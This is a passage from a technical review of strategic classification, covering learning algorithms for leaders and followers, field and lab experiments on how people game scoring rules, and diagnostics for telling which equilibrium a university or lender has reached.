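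Standard algorithms can do much worse than $T^{2/3}$. Explore-then-commit tries every action equally often and then keeps the one with the best average. Suppose the leader chooses between A and B, and the follower replies with X or Y. With A, the leader and follower get 0.6 and 0.4 if the reply is X, and 0.2 and 0 if it is Y. With B, they get 0.5 and 0.3 after X, and 0.4 and 0.2 after Y. X is always the follower's better reply, but the follower uses both equally while it is still exploring. The leader therefore averages 0.4 with A and 0.45 with B, and commits to B. The follower then settles on X, and both players get 0.1 less per round than they would with A for the rest of the game.

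The leader can solve this problem by first playing each action often enough for the follower to settle on good replies, then discarding those early results and starting its own exploration. A more flexible version follows this waiting period with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which picks the action with the highest payoff still plausible given the data. This version works with any follower whose errors shrink quickly enough.

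Faster learning is possible if outcomes that are nearly the same for one player are also nearly the same for the other. Both can then approach their original Stackelberg payoffs with a regret of about $\sqrt T$, and the leader can start learning immediately. The university's problem nearly meets this condition, since a student's small error in choosing how much to inflate changes the university's loss only slightly. A single applicant to the lender can violate the condition. An applicant who starts just above 0.5 gains almost nothing by climbing to 0.70, but whether they climb determines whether the lender makes an error.

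### Choosing an algorithm

If people can only guess at the classifier, publishing it is usually the simplest improvement. A decision-maker who has to keep it secret should change it rarely, and should not judge a new version by its first few rounds, when most people are still responding to the old one.

Publishing the classifier does not stop agents who plan ahead. Against them, the decision-maker should delay its use of new data. If it doesn't know how patient they are, it can assume they are very patient, because the regret bound grows only with the fourth root of the delay. A delay twice as long as necessary raises the bound by about 19%.

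If agents use no-regret algorithms, the decision-maker can safely repeat its best commitment, adjusted slightly to break ties. To do better, it must know how the agents learn, and the attempt could backfire if they change their method. If the decision-maker instead reacts to agents who are organised enough to lead, it should use an algorithm with low swap regret. Deng and colleagues cite a known method for turning any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

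When both sides learn from noisy results, early data are the least reliable, so an algorithm that averages over its whole history is a poor choice. The leader should wait for the follower to settle before comparing its own options.

Delays do less harm if the model used during the wait is reasonable. A lender who uses a cutoff of 0.60 while waiting makes half as many errors in that time as one who uses 0.50.

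## Checking how people respond and which outcome a system has reached

Most research on strategic classification simulates people's responses with a formula. A decision-maker who uses such a formula to choose a model, or to judge which outcome its learning procedure has reached, should check the formula against people's real responses.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test with real people of decision rules that anticipate gaming. They built a smartphone app for 1,557 people in Nairobi. It resembled the apps of digital lenders, which score loan applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid users each week based on a predicted characteristic, such as their income.

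Users in their model respond to rewards as the university's students do, but some find it easier to change their behaviour and so inflate it much more than others. Subtracting a constant therefore cannot undo the effect. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated that the user at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as the user at the 10th.

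To measure how hard each behaviour was to change, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra US cent per text, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours for each extra cent per person called. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, about a third of participants had no such reward in a typical week, which helped separate responses to the rewards from other changes in phone use.

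They then compared two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. To reward people who looked like high earners, it paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The rule that anticipated gaming deducted only 0.107 cents per outgoing text, because people can easily send fewer texts. The researchers also randomly chose who saw the formula. The table gives the typical prediction error across three outcomes (income, intelligence and phone activity) when the average payment was about $3.

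| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated that disclosure reduced performance by 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the other, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

Anticipating gaming therefore seems to help, but it may not explain the whole improvement. The second rule was better by $0.62 when people saw the formula, but also by $0.20 when they did not, possibly because its weights were smaller. The researchers chose outcomes partly because the two rules differed on them, and warn that these may not be typical. Phone use was a poor predictor to begin with, explaining only about 2% of the variation in income.

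The experiment is weaker evidence that people respond exactly as the formula predicts. For the standard income rule, the estimated costs imply about 11 fewer texts and one more call a week. People who saw the rule sent about 16 fewer texts and made 12 more calls, but the standard errors were 15 and 9. Those who knew only that the app rewarded high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the app rewarded, though these estimates were just as noisy. In other settings, people do act on guesses about hidden algorithms. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite a 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues in which candidates presented themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assessed them.

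### When people misread the classifier

People can respond badly even to a classifier they can see. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. Each participant saw a bar chart of the true weights an AI system gave to the parts of the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1. The table shows how many people found an optimal way to divide the time.

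| Parts of the application | Similar weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 of 27 | 5 of 24 |
| Four | 14 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

With two unequal weights, the résumé counted for more than twice as much as the cover letter. The best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter, even though the last four hours on the résumé were half as productive. On average, people spent 2.1 hours too few on the résumé. With four unequal weights, they spent 4.1 hours too few on the most important part, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important part, which was always a mistake. The study was small and nobody's own application was at stake. If the pattern holds more widely, though, a formula that assumes perfect responses will overestimate how much people change the feature with the highest weight.

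Even tiny mistakes can matter when a decision depends on a cutoff. Partly for this reason, *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), which proved that stable cutoffs disappear when some people game and others do not, argues that exact best response is too fragile an assumption. It proposes noisy responses instead, which Zrnic and colleagues describe as best responses to a perturbed version of the deployed model.

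Suppose each applicant misjudges the lender's cutoff by a tiny random amount, too low as often as too high. With a cutoff of 0.70, half of the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 stop just short of it, and the lender's error rate rises from zero to 10%. With a cutoff of 0.50, half of the unqualified applicants who try to reach it fall short, and the error rate drops from 20% to 10%. Every cutoff in between also gives 10%, so the best commitment loses its whole advantage. Applicants who knew they might be wrong could aim slightly higher, which would restore nearly all of that advantage. The lender therefore needs to know both what gaming costs people and whether they leave a safety margin.

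This example also illustrates Ebrahimi and colleagues' result that people's mistakes can help or hurt the decision-maker, depending on whether the mistakes mostly keep out unqualified or qualified people. Mistakes affect the university less because its students' responses change smoothly. If each student's estimate of the weight had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss at the best commitment would rise by only about 1%.

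Besides noisy responses, another alternative to perfect rationality is prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and risks. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) builds a model of strategic classification on it. Noisy-response models also leave out learning. As Zrnic and colleagues point out, they do not capture how quickly each side adapts.

### Three possible outcomes for the university

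Suppose the university knows its current weight but not which of three outcomes it has reached: a stable model, its own equilibrium or the students' equilibrium. The table shows what it would find in each case when inflating a test result has a cost of $c=1$. Losses are half the squared error, and the slope is the change in deployed loss per unit of weight if students respond fully to a weight that stays fixed.

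| Outcome | Current weight | Weight after refitting | Slope of deployed loss | Students' inflation | Best response to current weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| University leads | 0.590 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Students lead | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.848 | 0.492 | 0.805 |

Refitting distinguishes the university's equilibrium from the other two outcomes. The slope shows whether a different fixed weight would lower the university's loss. Comparing students' inflation with their best response can show that the students are leading.

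### Refitting on current data

The easiest check is to refit the model on the data it produced, without deploying the result. If the weight doesn't change, either the model is stable or a fast-updating university has finished adjusting to students who lead. Refitting would raise the weight if the system were at the equilibrium where the university leads. Björkegren and colleagues similarly warn that a standard rule trained on data from the equilibrium their method aims for may move away from it.

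A weight can change even if it is not the university's best commitment. For example, a weight of 0.5 would change to 0.8, and either weight in a retraining cycle would also change. The lender's cutoff of 0.70 is both stable and optimal, so a value that stays the same can still be the best commitment.

This check needs features and true labels from a single deployment. If true results are normally distributed, 100 students give a standard error of about 0.035 for the refitted weight, much less than the difference between 0.590 and 0.742. The university must refit the same kind of model with the same loss. If it allowed a constant term only in the refit, the weight would go to 1 in all three cases.

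Missing labels are a bigger problem for the lender. At a cutoff of 0.80, refitting lowers the cutoff only if the lender knows that some of the people it rejected would have repaid. If it sees repayment only from people it accepts, it finds no errors, and 0.80 looks stable. The lender can correct this by accepting a random 5% of the people it would normally reject and counting each of them 20 times when it refits. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would make about 30 extra loans, of which about five would be repaid and about 25 would not. The five repaid loans would be enough to show that the cutoff is too high.

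Changes unrelated to the classifier can also mislead the university. Suppose it is at the stable weight of 0.682, but this year's test is harder and lowers everyone's result by 0.1. The average result is then 0.582, and refitting gives a weight of 0.747. Because this is higher than the current weight, the university might wrongly conclude that it is at its own equilibrium, where it keeps the weight low to discourage inflation.

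### Changing the deployed model slightly

The university has to deploy a different commitment to find out whether it would be better. Suppose it tries weights of 0.632 and 0.732, on either side of the stable weight, and waits for students to respond each time. The resulting losses are 0.147 and 0.179. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives a slope of about 0.32, so a lower weight would be better. Around 0.590, the same experiment gives almost the same loss on both sides.

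With about 210 students at each weight, the difference in loss around 0.682 would be twice its standard error, again assuming normally distributed results. Halving the change in weight would halve the difference, so the test would need about four times as many students.

The university also has to wait until students have fully adjusted before it measures the losses. If it measures before they respond at all, it finds a slope of zero at the stable weight, 0.682, which makes that weight look like the best commitment. If students have made half their adjustment, it finds a slope of 0.16 there instead of 0.32. At 0.590, it finds a slope of $-0.10$ instead of zero, which suggests raising the weight even though it is already the best commitment.

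A zero slope has other explanations too. The slope is zero at the worst model in the example of Miller and colleagues, and at any cutoff below 0.2 for the lender. At a cutoff of 0.70, the lender's error rate has no single slope, because it falls on one side and rises on the other. It is therefore safer to measure the loss at the current model and on both sides of it, and to check that the loss is higher on both sides. Even then, a much better model may exist further away.

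Missing labels distort this experiment as well. A lender that sees repayment outcomes only for accepted applicants finds no errors at any cutoff of 0.70 or higher, so it cannot tell that 0.70 is better than 0.80.

Changes over time are easier to deal with, because the university can randomly assign students to the two weights in the same year. Each student must know which weight applies to them. The Kenyan researchers likewise gave people different rules in the same week and told them the details. Keeping a third group on the current weight would also show how much results were changing for other reasons.

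If students are leading, the experiment changes the order of play. Once students see that the university will keep a weight fixed while it measures the results, they have no reason to limit their inflation. At a fixed weight of 0.805, they would inflate by 0.805, and the university's loss would rise from 0.097 to 0.229. A university that benefits from following should look for signs of restraint before it runs a long experiment on everybody.

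### Comparing people's shift with their best response

When students lead, they inflate by 0.492, although their best response to the posted weight is 0.805. To detect this restraint, the university must know what results would be without gaming and what inflation costs students. The Kenyan study estimated natural behaviour from weeks in which people had no reward for changing it, and costs from random variation in the rewards. A university could give some students a test that does not count towards admission, although they might reduce their honest effort as well as their gaming.

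Where a rule is already in use, the decision-maker can vary it at random to estimate natural behaviour and costs together. To study people who appear only once, as many loan applicants do, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew one week per person from their data and estimated the costs again. The average estimates correlated at 0.9987 with those from the full data, but some results from single draws varied widely.

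Surveys are a cheaper but less reliable substitute. In the experiment, changing the number of outgoing calls cost about 14 times as much as changing the number of outgoing texts, while survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.4. According to the study's model, a rule built on the survey answers would achieve about four fifths of the improvement in predicting income that measured costs allow, but none of the improvement in predicting intelligence.

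Measured costs may also stop predicting behaviour when enforcement changes, because heavier auditing can lead people to improve instead of faking, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example.

Restraint can have several causes besides anticipation. Each of these would also produce average inflation of 0.492 at a weight of 0.805:

- Inflation has a cost of 1.64, which the university has underestimated as 1.
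- About 39% of students never game, and the rest best-respond.
- Students started without any inflation and have closed 5% of the gap each week for about 18 weeks.
- The university secretly raised the weight from 0.492, and students are still responding to the old one.

The last case follows from the model of Shao and colleagues, in which people estimate a hidden classifier from earlier ones. Students might also misjudge the weight, as participants in the application study did. If the university can estimate each student's inflation, it can recognise a mixture of students who game fully and others who do not game at all. Measuring again later would identify students who are still adjusting.

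The university could test for anticipation by promising a small group of students that their weight will stay at 0.805 whatever they do. Students who held back because they expected a reaction would then raise their inflation towards 0.805, while those who held back because gaming is hard would not. The university should also look for signs that students are organised, as the ride-hailing drivers were, because organisation would be more direct evidence of leadership than any average.

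### Measuring how fast people adapt

The choice of who leads and the length of an experiment both depend on how quickly people respond. The rate of data drift, which Zrnic and colleagues suggest monitoring, can be a misleading measure of this speed. Data stop shifting once people have settled, however fast they can move, and may shift for unrelated reasons. A decision-maker learns more by changing the model once, keeping the new version fixed, and recording the response at regular intervals.

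Suppose students close 5% of the gap to their best response each week, and the university lowers its weight from 0.590 to 0.540. Average inflation falls from 0.590 to 0.570 after ten weeks and to 0.558 after twenty. The second fall, 0.012, is 60% of the first, 0.020. So about 60% of the gap remains after every ten weeks, which corresponds to 95% after every week. The university can conclude that 90% of the response takes about 45 weeks, and 99% about 90 weeks. It can also predict where inflation will settle:

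$$0.590-\frac{0.020}{1-0.6}=0.540.$$

This could save the university from waiting for the full response, but the calculation needs precise measurements. Test results have a standard deviation of 1, so the university would need about 56,000 students at each date for a fall of 0.012 to be twice its standard error. Changing the weight by ten times as much would reduce that number to about 560, but it would lower the weight to 0.090, where the university's loss is almost three times as high. Comparing the same people over time, as the Kenyan researchers did, can give more precise estimates because it removes lasting differences between people.

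The calculation also assumes that everyone adapts at the same constant speed. If some people respond at once and others take years, the response will seem to level off long before it has finished. People may also find easier ways to game a rule after the measurements end. Björkegren and colleagues tried to allow for this by using focus groups to find the most effective methods, then discussing with each participant how to change their behaviour. But participants had only a week to respond to each reward, so the estimated costs may be too high for a rule that stays in place for years.

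Some responses appear suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day. Thirty accounts would hardly have changed the lender's averages during those months, so a lender also needs to look for small groups of accounts that seem to be testing its rules.
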